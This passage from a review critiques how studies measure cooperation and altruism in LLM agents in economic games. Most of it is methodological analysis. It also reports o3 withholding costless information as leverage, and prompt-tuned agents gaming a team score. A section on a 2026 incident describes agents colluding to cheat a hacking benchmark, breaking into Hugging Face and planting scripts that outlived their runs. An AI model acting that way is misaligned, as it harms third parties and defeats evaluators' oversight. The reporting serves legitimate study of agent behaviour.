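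The payoffs at a risk of 0.9 explain the reversal. In a group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, the Qwen agent earns 9.5 units on average and the Gemini agents 9.2. Everyone would have earned 20 if Qwen had contributed its share, so Qwen lowered its own payoff, but it lowered the others' slightly more. If these six are the only agents, Qwen looks like the one to copy. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, most of the Gemini agents are in other groups and earn 20, so the average Gemini agent earns about 18 and Qwen's 9.5 no longer looks attractive.

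The switch to Gemini already happens with seven or eight agents. It doesn't happen at a risk of 0.1, where Qwen is the favorite in both populations. The winners can also change if payoffs only weakly influence copying or if one of the five models is missing. The payoffs come from real games, but no agents copied each other. The study also covers only one type of game, in English, with one model from each provider and ten games per condition. It is good evidence that these five models mostly ignored the size of the risk in this game, but much weaker evidence about how language models in general respond to incentives.

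### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes the cost of helping instead. Ten copies of a model work for the same fictional company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, send one, or submit a finished task worth $10,000. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

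Sending a piece therefore has no effect on the sender's own outcome and helps others. An agent that gives any positive weight to others' outcomes has a reason to send it, and so does an agent that only follows its instructions. A scripted team that asks for everything, answers every request and submits at once completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 16.9% of that.

A low total could mean that agents refused to help or that they were bad at the job. To separate these explanations, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program requests every missing piece, so the agent only has to reply and submit. In the other, a program answers every request truthfully, so the agent only has to ask and submit.

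| Tasks completed, as a share of the scripted team's | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
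| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Automating requests and replies separately helps show why a model does badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly with nothing automated. Flash did well once the program made its requests, so its problem was asking for information. o3 did well only when the program answered for it, which suggests that its replies were the problem. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini show the same pattern as o3, which is the paper's main evidence that these three models withheld information deliberately.

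There is further evidence of this for o3. It wrote about withholding or leverage in 39% of its private notes, and once called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to 100 tasks.

But other explanations fit some of the results better:

- *Overload.* The program sends requests for every missing piece to every agent that holds it, in every round. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already had everything, compared with 100% when replies were automated. An agent that was merely guarding its information would still submit its own finished tasks. If o3 had submitted all of them, it would have completed about 73 tasks, or 36% of the scripted team's total. This is still low, but more than twice the published figure.
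- *A misunderstanding of the rules.* One of o3's notes proposes to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". An agent that keeps a copy of whatever it sends has no reason to worry about this. If o3 believed that sending a piece meant losing it, then it didn't think that helping was free.
- *Uncertainty about what cooperating involves.* A short list of steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) raised o3's output by 83% without paying it anything. GPT-5-mini gained more from the list than from the bonus.

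The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is particularly weak. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output fell by two-thirds when the program took over making requests, which fits an agent that can't keep up with its messages much better than one that is unwilling to share.

The bonus rewarded only sharing, but o3's rate of answering requests rose just from 60% to 69%, while its rate of submitting ready tasks rose from 45% to 77%. Much of the improvement therefore came from work that the bonus didn't reward, so o3's response to the bonus doesn't settle the question either.

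o3 probably did withhold information deliberately some of the time, given how often it wrote about doing so. How much of its shortfall this explains is unclear. A better test would automate submissions as well, send no more requests than the agents themselves do, and state next to the "send" action that the sender keeps a copy. As for the title, the correlation between the eight models' general ability and their output was 0.16, which is no evidence that more capable models cooperate less.

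### When cooperation did rise with the return

These two studies might suggest that language models pay no attention to payoffs, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found otherwise. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a model play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. The researchers varied the multiplier, which changes the effects of one contribution as follows:

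| Multiplier | Private effect | Effect on others | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −6.3 | +7.3 | +1 |
| 2.0 | −3.3 | +13.3 | +10 |
| 2.9 | −0.3 | +19.3 | +19 |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large contributed more often at higher multipliers, in both English and Vietnamese and in most rounds. Each condition had only six to ten runs, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared across models and languages.

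The form of the choice may be one reason for the different result. When six players must reach 120 units over ten rounds, an equal share is 2 units each per round, and an agent can settle on that number without considering the risk, whereas a choice between contributing and keeping 10 units has no such obvious answer. The prompts for that choice also included worked examples of the payoffs at the current multiplier, so the agents could see what a contribution would cost them. The models were different too, and not every model responds to the multiplier. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for example, Llama's contributions stayed the same when the multiplier changed.

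In the same 2025 paper, researchers multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the ratio between the agent's cost and its partner's gain unchanged. An agent with a fixed preference weight should play the same way at every scale, but GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large.

The multiplier experiment shows that these models respond to incentives, but not which ones. Between the lowest and highest multipliers, the agent's loss from contributing falls by 95% while the benefit to others rises by a factor of 2.6. A selfish agent that sometimes makes mistakes would contribute more because it loses less by doing so, and a generous agent would also contribute more because others gain more. Varying the agent's return and the others' return separately, as in the experiment with students, would distinguish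 the two. For example, the experimenter could keep the agent's loss at 3.3 units and raise the others' combined gain from 7.3 to 19.3. If contributions still went up, the agent would be responding to what the others receive.

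## Classifying each action by its effect on the agent and on the group

A researcher can classify each action by its effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's total, instead of designating one option as the cooperative one. This requires only a payoff formula and a record of every move. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) did this in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* for a simulated city in which 225 copies of one model decide where to live.

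### The city and the nine categories

The city has nine blocks with 50 places each. At every step, an agent stays where it is or moves to any block that isn't full. Its utility depends only on the density ρ of its block, which is the share of places taken:

utility = 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if ρ is above 0.5

An agent in a half-full block gets 1, the maximum, and the city's total is highest, at 225, when every block has 25 agents. A block slightly over half full is better for an agent than one under half full by the same amount, so agents have a reason to leave the emptier blocks, which makes those blocks worse for whoever remains. The design goes back to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) solved a version of that model exactly for agents that follow a fixed rule.

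Suppose an agent leaves a block of 20 for a block of 30. Its utility was 0.80, and in the new block, which now holds 31, it is 0.88. The private effect is +0.08. The 19 old neighbors lose 0.04 each, or 0.76 together, and the 30 new ones lose 0.02 each, or 0.60. The total therefore falls by 1.28. Li and colleagues call this a selfish gain, one of nine categories:

| | Total rises | Total unchanged | Total falls |
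|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains | Win-win | Neutral self-gain | Selfish gain |
| Agent unaffected | Costless altruism | Futile move | Inadvertent sabotage |
| Agent loses | Altruistic sacrifice | Pointless self-harm | Lose-lose |

The published results merge some of these. "Altruistic" covers costless altruism and sacrifice, and "egoistic" covers selfish gain and inadvertent sabotage. With the main prompt, the six models did as follows (the rest of each model's moves left the total unchanged):

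| | Final total, share of best | Altruistic | Win-win | Egoistic | Lose-lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 0% | 10.7% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 31.2% | 21.9% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 51.9% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |

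Li and colleagues conclude that there are two types of model: "adaptive egoists" (the first three) and "altruistic optimizers" (the last three).

The final total alone would have hidden how the agents reached it. Qwen's city reached 93% of the best total without one altruistic move, and a third of its moves were lose-lose, hurting both the mover and the total. DeepSeek-V3.1's city ended at the optimum when the agents had a public message board, but 36% of its moves were then lose-lose, up from 3%. Some agents may have left their blocks and come back. Once every block holds 25 agents, an agent that moves loses 0.02 and the city loses 1.48, and moving back is a win-win that restores both. The 32% win-win share in that condition is consistent with this explanation. But the lose-lose share rose to 36% with only one of three prompts. With the other two, the share with a message board was 9%.

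Qwen's score of 93% is about what a city would have scored if nobody had ever moved. Two agents' logs from the first step record totals of 210 and 213, or 94% and 95% of the best total. The two OpenAI models, at 86%, left their cities worse off than at the start. For o3-mini with a message board, the published total and inequality index match those of a city with two empty blocks, six blocks of 32 and one of 33.

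### From signs to sizes

The utility formula gives the size of each effect as well as its sign. The next table gives both for seven moves, including three that Li and colleagues quote from the agents' logs. It shows block sizes before each move.

| Move | Private effect | Effect on others | Group effect | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 30 | +0.08 | −1.36 | −1.28 | Selfish gain |
| From 24 to 26 (o1-mini made it) | 0 | −1.44 | −1.44 | Inadvertent sabotage |
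| From 27 to 23 | 0 | +1.44 | +1.44 | Costless altruism |
| From 26 to 23 (DeepSeek-R1 made it) | −0.02 | +1.42 | +1.40 | Altruistic sacrifice |
| From 31 to 8 (o1-mini refused it) | −0.52 | +0.92 | +0.40 | Altruistic sacrifice |
| From 5 to 25 | +0.78 | −0.66 | +0.12 | Win-win |
| From 32 to an empty block | −0.82 | +0.62 | −0.20 | Lose-lose |

DeepSeek-R1's sacrifice lowered its own utility by 0.02 and raised the others' by 1.42. Any agent that gives the others' utility more than about 1.4% of the weight it gives its own would do the same. The move that o1-mini refused would have lowered its own utility by 0.52 and raised the others' by 0.92, so an agent would need a weight above 57% to make it. An agent with a weight of 30% would have made both of these decisions, so they don't show that one model is more altruistic than the other. o1-mini's move from 24 to 26 is better evidence, because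 it lowered the total by 1.44 for a gain that o1-mini put at 0.02.

The agent seems to have gained nothing from that move. Li and colleagues present it as a classic selfish gain, and the log lists the agent's utility as 0.96 before the move and 0.98 after it. But if the log's totals are right, the agent joined a block of 26 and made it 27, which lowered utility there from 0.98 to 0.96. The agent meant to benefit while making the city worse off, but it did not benefit, so its intention and the move's effect belong in different categories. Merging those categories hides the difference, just as merging sacrifice with altruism that requires none hides how many of Gemini's altruistic moves left the agent worse off. Some did, since Gemini agents announced on the message board that they were accepting a small personal loss.

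The category names can also mislead, because the columns use the group's total payoff, which includes the agent's own. The move from a block of 5 to one of 25 counts as "win-win" even though it makes every other affected resident worse off, because the agent gains more than the others lose combined. The move to an empty block counts as "lose-lose" even though it helps 31 neighbors. Giving a partner 50 points in a dictator game counts as "pointless self-harm" because the total stays the same. Classifying actions by their effect on others instead of on the total would avoid all three problems.

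Adding up the sizes of the effects can reverse a conclusion based only on their signs. For example, two agents might each begin by moving from 20 to 30. The first agent then moves from 26 to 23, and the second from 31 to 8. Both agents' moves are 50% selfish gains and 50% sacrifices. But in total, the first agent has left itself and the others each 0.06 better off, while the second has left itself and the others each 0.44 worse off.

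### The baseline and the order of moves

Li and colleagues don't say exactly what baseline they measure an action's effect against. Suppose two agents leave two different blocks of 26 in the same step, both for a block of 23. Measured from the start of the step, each move is a sacrifice of 0.02. If we count the moves one after the other, the first is still a sacrifice, but the second agent brings the block up to 25 and gains 0.02, so its move is a win-win.

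The first agent eventually gains too, since it lives in the block of 25. Something similar happened to the DeepSeek-R1 agent, which gave up 0.02 in the first step. By the next step, every block held 25 and the agent's utility was 1.00, higher than before its sacrifice. A selfish agent that expected the others to spread out could have made the same move. The private effect doesn't capture this motive because it holds the others' choices fixed.

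The order matters even more in a badly crowded city. The first agent to leave a block of 32 for an empty one loses 0.82 and lowers the total by 0.20. The second and third agents to join it from other blocks of 32 also lower the total, and the fourth raises it. Repairing o3-mini's city would therefore start with several "lose-lose" moves, although it would eventually add 32 to the total.

The percentages also depend on the total number of moves, which Li and colleagues don't report. Gemini's shares would match 7 altruistic moves, 5 win-wins and 1 neutral move out of 13. A group that reaches the optimum quickly stops moving, so its percentages come from a few early moves, whereas a group that never settles makes hundreds. The percentages also omit offers an agent turned down, like the one o1-mini refused. A better denominator for each kind of move is the number of times the agent could have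 made it.

A usable report would thus give the number of moves, the summed private effect and the summed effect on others for each category, how often agents took each kind of opportunity, and the moment from which the researcher measured the effects. Rule-following agents could supply a comparison. In the model by Grauwin and colleagues, a parameter called α sets how far an agent takes the others into account. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), agents with α = 1 fill every block exactly halfway. Running such agents at several values of α from the same starting positions would show what a given mix of categories looks like when the motive is known. (Researchers can also work in the other direction and infer the weight from a model's choices.)

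### What the prompt asked for

The main prompt gave the formula for the city's total and asked each agent to explain its choice "considering both your personal reward and the system's collective reward", so an agent that weighs the two is following the prompt. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the altruism of Gemini and the DeepSeek models as inherent.

There is some evidence that this request wasn't decisive. A simpler prompt left it out, and Gemini's altruistic share was still 52% and o3-mini's still zero. But the simpler prompt also stated the city's total as a reward, so no condition shows what the models do when the prompt doesn't mention the group. All six models received the same text, so the contrast between o3-mini and Gemini reflects a difference in how the models resolve an instruction with two goals.

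The egoists' behavior was less stable than the paper suggests. A third prompt asked agents to think about how others would react to them. With that prompt and no message board, o1-mini made no egoistic moves, compared with 14.5% under the main prompt, and its city ended at 94% of the best total instead of 86%. The message board, which Li and colleagues describe as a catalyst for altruism, lowered o3-mini's share of egoistic moves from 54.5% to 33.9% with the main prompt but raised it from 26.3% to 63.5% with the third.

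### Holding the group's gain fixed

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) starts from a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström described in 1982. When a team shares the results of hidden effort, a member may skip work that is worth more to the team than the effort it takes, because the member's own share is worth less than that effort. In Malenfant's game, each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying for a query and giving up a small job of its own worth 0.35.

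In the controlled version, a script plays the partner, and the team succeeds only if the tested agent queries. Success is worth 1 point in total, of which the agent receives a share α and the partner the rest. If a query costs k, then

private effect = α − 0.35 − k, effect on others = 1 − α, group effect = 0.65 − k

Changing α therefore moves points between the two agents without changing what the group gains. The table shows the effects at a query cost of 0.10, next to how often three models queried at the same private effect, averaged over nine query costs:

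| Agent's share α | Private effect | Effect on others | Group effect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.60 | +0.55 | 0% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0 | +0.55 | +0.55 | 68.9% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.55 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The rows correspond to sacrifice, costless altruism and win-win in the nine-way classification, so the two studies are comparable. Malenfant's design is cleaner because the experimenter sets the sizes of the effects and the agent can't alter them by moving first. As α rises, the partner gets less, so a rise in querying can't come from concern for the partner. An agent can make a selfish gain only by not querying. At a share of 0.40, an agent that does its own job instead of querying ends up 0.05 better off and leaves the group 0.55 worse off.

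Sol and Nemotron followed their private payoff when it was positive or negative. When it was zero, Sol mostly helped and Nemotron mostly didn't. Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lost it points, and Opus in 46.3%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so confusion is an unlikely explanation, and in some of their written reasons they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Opus queried in only 14.8% of decisions when the loss was 0.05, well below its rate across all losing decisions, so it must have queried more often at some of the larger losses. No fixed weight on the partner's payoff would produce that pattern, and a table that records only the sign of each effect wouldn't show it.

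Fable's generosity also did not carry over to the full game, where both players are models and a query helps only if the warning gets through and the partner acts on it. Fable queried 26.7% of the time there, and its teams never succeeded. Part of the drop may be because a query's effect on others is certain with a scripted partner but not with another model. Either way, it would have been premature to call Fable "altruistic" based on the controlled test alone.

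Malenfant gives another example of how a group score can hide what agents do. After automatic prompt tuning, teams of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22% success to 100%, while their queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The agents had learned that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

To measure what a query contributes, Malenfant replays the episode without it and compares the team's scores, net of costs. This makes the baseline explicit and shows how large the contribution is. With a different tuning method that rewarded useful queries, Opus queried every time in three versions of the game. Querying beat the best alternative in 100% of cases in the first version, 25% in the second and none in the third, where it was a wasted contribution.

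### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working separately on a hacking benchmark found a way to communicate. They began looking for ways to cheat, which led many of them to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organization METR examined their messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes agents that risked or gave up their own task to get information for the others.

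Some of these agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it, though they would almost certainly fail if none did. Others planted scripts that would report on the scoring process after their own run had ended. One agent tried a method that might crash it permanently, and its record stops right after. Another had promised to take part in an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and apparently gave in when a third agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

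The agents' own reasoning often suggests that they thought they had little to lose by these apparently altruistic sacrifices. Many had already seen the secret string that would prove a successful attack, and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for having obtained it improperly. One such agent, with a very large budget left, wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By its own estimate, it was helping the group at almost no loss to itself. However, METR understands that OpenAI never ran this check, so the agent could have submitted the string and passed. If so, its real loss was much larger than it believed, the reverse of o1-mini's imaginary gain.

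The benefit to the group is just as hard to determine. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that METR studied, so some sacrifices may have achieved little. "The group" here also includes only the agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face were harmed in ways that don't appear in any agent's score, and an act that helped a thousand agents to cheat could be harmful overall once the effects on those companies are included.

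METR's cases support the basic distinction between effects on the agent and effects on the group, since the agents weighed their own prospects against the others' and sometimes chose the others'. But the cases don't provide enough information to calculate percentages, because nobody had defined a payoff beyond passing the task, and METR gives examples of volunteers without reporting how many agents refused. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose. One agent compared the risk to its own task with the likely benefit, judged the risk greater, and deleted its own script minutes before submitting.

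In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggests three possible causes: a trained tendency to give in to persuasion, the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards agents for a shared result. The repeated urging in METR's examples fits the first, but Rubin presents all three as hypotheses. Such cases may not reflect a fixed trait, since one sentence of framing swung the votes on self-removal in the simulated fishery described earlier. Rehm found that an appeal to communal duty made agents more willing to remove themselves but no more willing to expel a peer, while an appeal to self-interest made them less willing to remove themselves and more willing to expel a peer.

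## Testing how agents respond to what others do

An agent that contributes half its tokens every round may have a fixed habit, or it may be copying partners who also contribute half. In self-play, if four copies of a model each contribute 10 of their 20 tokens in the first round, they will keep contributing 10 whether their rule is to always give 10 or to match the others' average. The two rules lead to different contributions only when a partner gives a different amount, so the experimenter has to control what the agent sees its partners do to tell the rules apart.

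### Asking for the whole schedule

Economists can do this in a single round. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave 44 students a four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. After correctly answering ten questions about the payoffs, each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with 21 blanks, writing how much to give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20.

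Either decision could determine how much real money a participant earned. A roll of a four-sided die selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, the fourth gave whatever they had written next to 6. The game ran only once, so nobody could build a reputation or hope for a later reward.

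The ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, or 33.5%. The tables showed several types of people behind that number:

- Half the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others did.
- Thirteen wrote 0 in every row.
- Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.
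- Three fitted none of these patterns.

*Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) uses the same method and describes conditional cooperation as the most common behavior in social dilemmas.

In this game, neither the private effect of a contribution nor its effect on others depends on what the others give. An agent with a fixed preference weight should therefore write the same number in every row. Gächter (2007) makes this point in *Conditional Cooperation* about altruism and the "warm glow" of giving, neither of which depends on what other people do. A schedule that rises with the others' contributions needs another explanation, such as reciprocity or a wish for equal outcomes. The agent's guess about what the others give can't explain the rise, because the table states the amount.

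A flat schedule is less informative. Five agents described earlier all contributed everything. Of these, the equal-splitter would match the average in each row, and the strategist would write zeros because nobody can react afterwards. But the altruist, the group maximizer and the confused agent would all write 20 in every row. A rising schedule can also come from confusion, and researchers still dispute whether this explains why some people appear to match computers' contributions.

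The schedules may explain why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. Suppose three players each match what the others gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 2 in the fifth. The cooperation rate falls even though no player's schedule has changed.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) adapted the method for Qwen 2.5 models by telling each model the others' average contribution and recording its reply. Teo also had groups of the models play ten rounds. Contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and the models didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play that suits the type of game and keep to it. The flat contributions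 alone don't establish this, because contributions would also stay flat if copies of a model matched each other's contributions exactly.

Experimenters who use the method on a model should ask about each row in a separate conversation. Whoever fills in a table with 21 blanks may be tempted to vary the answers, but a model that sees only one row can't adjust its answer to differ from the others.

### Scripted partners and replies to the last move

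A scripted partner, like the two versions of Kate in MoralSim, lets the agent play real rounds while the experimenter controls what it encounters. But two scripts test the agent's response to only two patterns of behavior, and if the partner always cooperates, the experimenter can't see what the agent does after a betrayal. Agents can also respond to their partners' behavior for reasons other than reciprocity. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, Claude and Gemini contributed less alongside generous partners mostly because the pool filled up sooner.

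Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked for a reply to every possible last move. Their prompt described a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, labeled the options L and R, and stated what both players had done in the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. Four of the five models cooperated this often:

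| Times cooperated, out of 50 | First move | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the agent had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The fifth, GPT-5, fell between Claude and Gemini. It cooperated 27 times out of 50 after it alone had defected.

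When the five models played each other and themselves for "at least ten" rounds, every player cooperated in every round, so all five would have a cooperation rate of 100%. But the reply rates in the table imply very different results if two copies of the same model have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The GPT-4o copies would defect from then on and earn 1 point a round each instead of 3. The Claude copies would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points. The Llama copies would return to mutual cooperation after about four rounds on average, and the Gemini copies after nine or ten.

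This calculation assumes that only the last round matters, which isn't quite true. When Pal and colleagues put two past rounds in the prompt, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. The replies also depend on the rest of the prompt. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defect. A table of replies therefore describes a model's behavior with a particular prompt and number of past rounds.

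### Starting like people and ending differently

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve small open models with published results from human experiments. In the public goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 points each, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each player. A model counted as matching people if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human average lay within ±10 percentage points. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight matched people in the first round and none did in the last. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less.

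| Average contribution | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Scripted conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |

The matches between agents' and people's first-round averages are weak evidence of human-like behavior. Giving half is an obvious choice for an agent that hasn't calculated anything, and Qwen3-14B gave half in every run. People reach the same average through a mix of free riders, full contributors and people who give amounts in between.

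The last-round mismatches are also hard to interpret because each group consisted of copies of the same model. If we drew random groups of four from the students in the 2001 experiment, about three-quarters of the groups would include someone who wrote 0 in every row. A group of Qwen3-14B copies has no such member to lower the others' contributions, so its constant 50% fits both a fixed habit and exact matching, while Gemma's rise from 50% to 99% fits neither. Placing each model with partners who contribute different amounts would show which models respond to what others contribute.

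Bin Tareaf ran into the same problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the other player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In a modified version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so a responder trying to get the most points should reject any offer below 40. Only offers between 30 and 40 could distinguish models that had worked this out from models that repeated the human pattern. For seven of the nine models, the copy making the offers never offered an amount in that range.

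In the original design, the range of offers depended on the model under test, so Bin Tareaf gave the responders a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 for certain. A single rejection rate would have hidden these differences.

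Experimenters can also mistake the effect of a small prompt change for a response to partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, listing the two options in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Experimenters measuring a response curve should therefore vary the order of the options at every point on the curve.

### The same average from different individuals

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had models replay a large prisoner's dilemma from an earlier experiment with people. In one version, 625 players occupy a grid, and each has four neighbors. Each round, a player makes a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applies to all its neighbors. Cooperating earns 7 points from each neighbor who cooperates, and defecting earns 10. Neither choice earns anything from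 a neighbor who defects.

The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was the closest to people's, so this match is not independent evidence that it behaves like people. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates. Players in the uneven network have between 2 and 16 neighbors, and in the last two rows the neighbors change every round.

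| | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbors | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Like people's, Llama's cooperation fell early and then leveled off. But on the grid, its agents differed little in how often they cooperated. If every agent cooperated at random 29.1% of the time, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.064 in their cooperation rates over 50 rounds, so lasting differences between agents can explain little of the observed spread. The differences among people were real, and some were far more cooperative than others. The spread on the uneven network is closer to the human one, perhaps because the agents there have such different numbers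 of neighbors.

A simulated population can approximate people's average cooperation over time even when most of its agents ignore their neighbors. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the grid's Llama agents with agents that chose at random, regardless of what their neighbors did. The average curve came closest to people's when 60% of the agents were random, which halved the error.

They then calculated how often players cooperated depending on how many of their neighbors had cooperated in the previous round. They plotted separate curves for players who had cooperated in that round and those who had defected. On the grid, Llama's curve after cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, the difference was 22 points, and Llama's curve sloped the opposite way from people's. Making 20% of the agents act randomly reduced the gap after cooperating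 to 25 points.

Such curves show that the model and people respond differently, but not why. In this game, how cooperating changes payoffs depends on what the neighbors do. If k of an agent's four neighbors cooperate, the agent gives up 3k points by cooperating and raises its neighbors' combined payoff by 40 − 3k. The agent gives up nothing when all four defect and 12 points when all four cooperate, while the neighbors' gain falls from 40 to 28. An agent with a fixed preference weight should therefore cooperate less when it expects more cooperation, so such a weight alone could explain a falling curve but not a rising one.

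Free play also makes it hard to separate cause from effect, because the neighbors' last moves are partly reactions to the agent's own earlier moves. A cooperative agent may have cooperative neighbors because it has encouraged them to cooperate. A contribution schedule or a scripted partner avoids this problem because the experimenter sets what the others do.

### What agents believe about their partners

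In the network study, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told agents in the prompt that their neighbors were humans, and report that this substantially affected the results. An agent can respond to what it believes about its partners before those partners act.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested this with a 20-round public goods game. Each of two models received 10 points a round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 to both players. The researchers told a model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself, by name. The second statement was false, since GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 always played Qwen3. In a second study, they reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The table shows how many more points models contributed when they believed they were playing themselves:

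| Change in contribution, out of 10 | Both told to prioritize the collective | Both told to prioritize themselves | Collective, second study | Themselves, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In other combinations of prompts, the change reached about 4 points. For most models, gaps of 2 to 3 points already appeared in the first round of the first study, when agents had no behavior to respond to. Selfish agents may have contributed more for strategic reasons, since if a copy will choose whatever the agent chooses, each point contributed returns 1.6 points to the agent instead of 0.8. This doesn't explain why agents told to prioritize the collective gave less.

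What a model is told about its partners does affect how much it gives, but not in a consistent direction. In a third study, each model actually played three copies of itself, and Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt gave up to 2.5 points more when told this. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in that study were statistically significant. Experimenters should therefore report exactly what the prompt says about the partners. They can also run the same scripted partner under different descriptions to separate the effect of the description from the effect of the partner's behavior.

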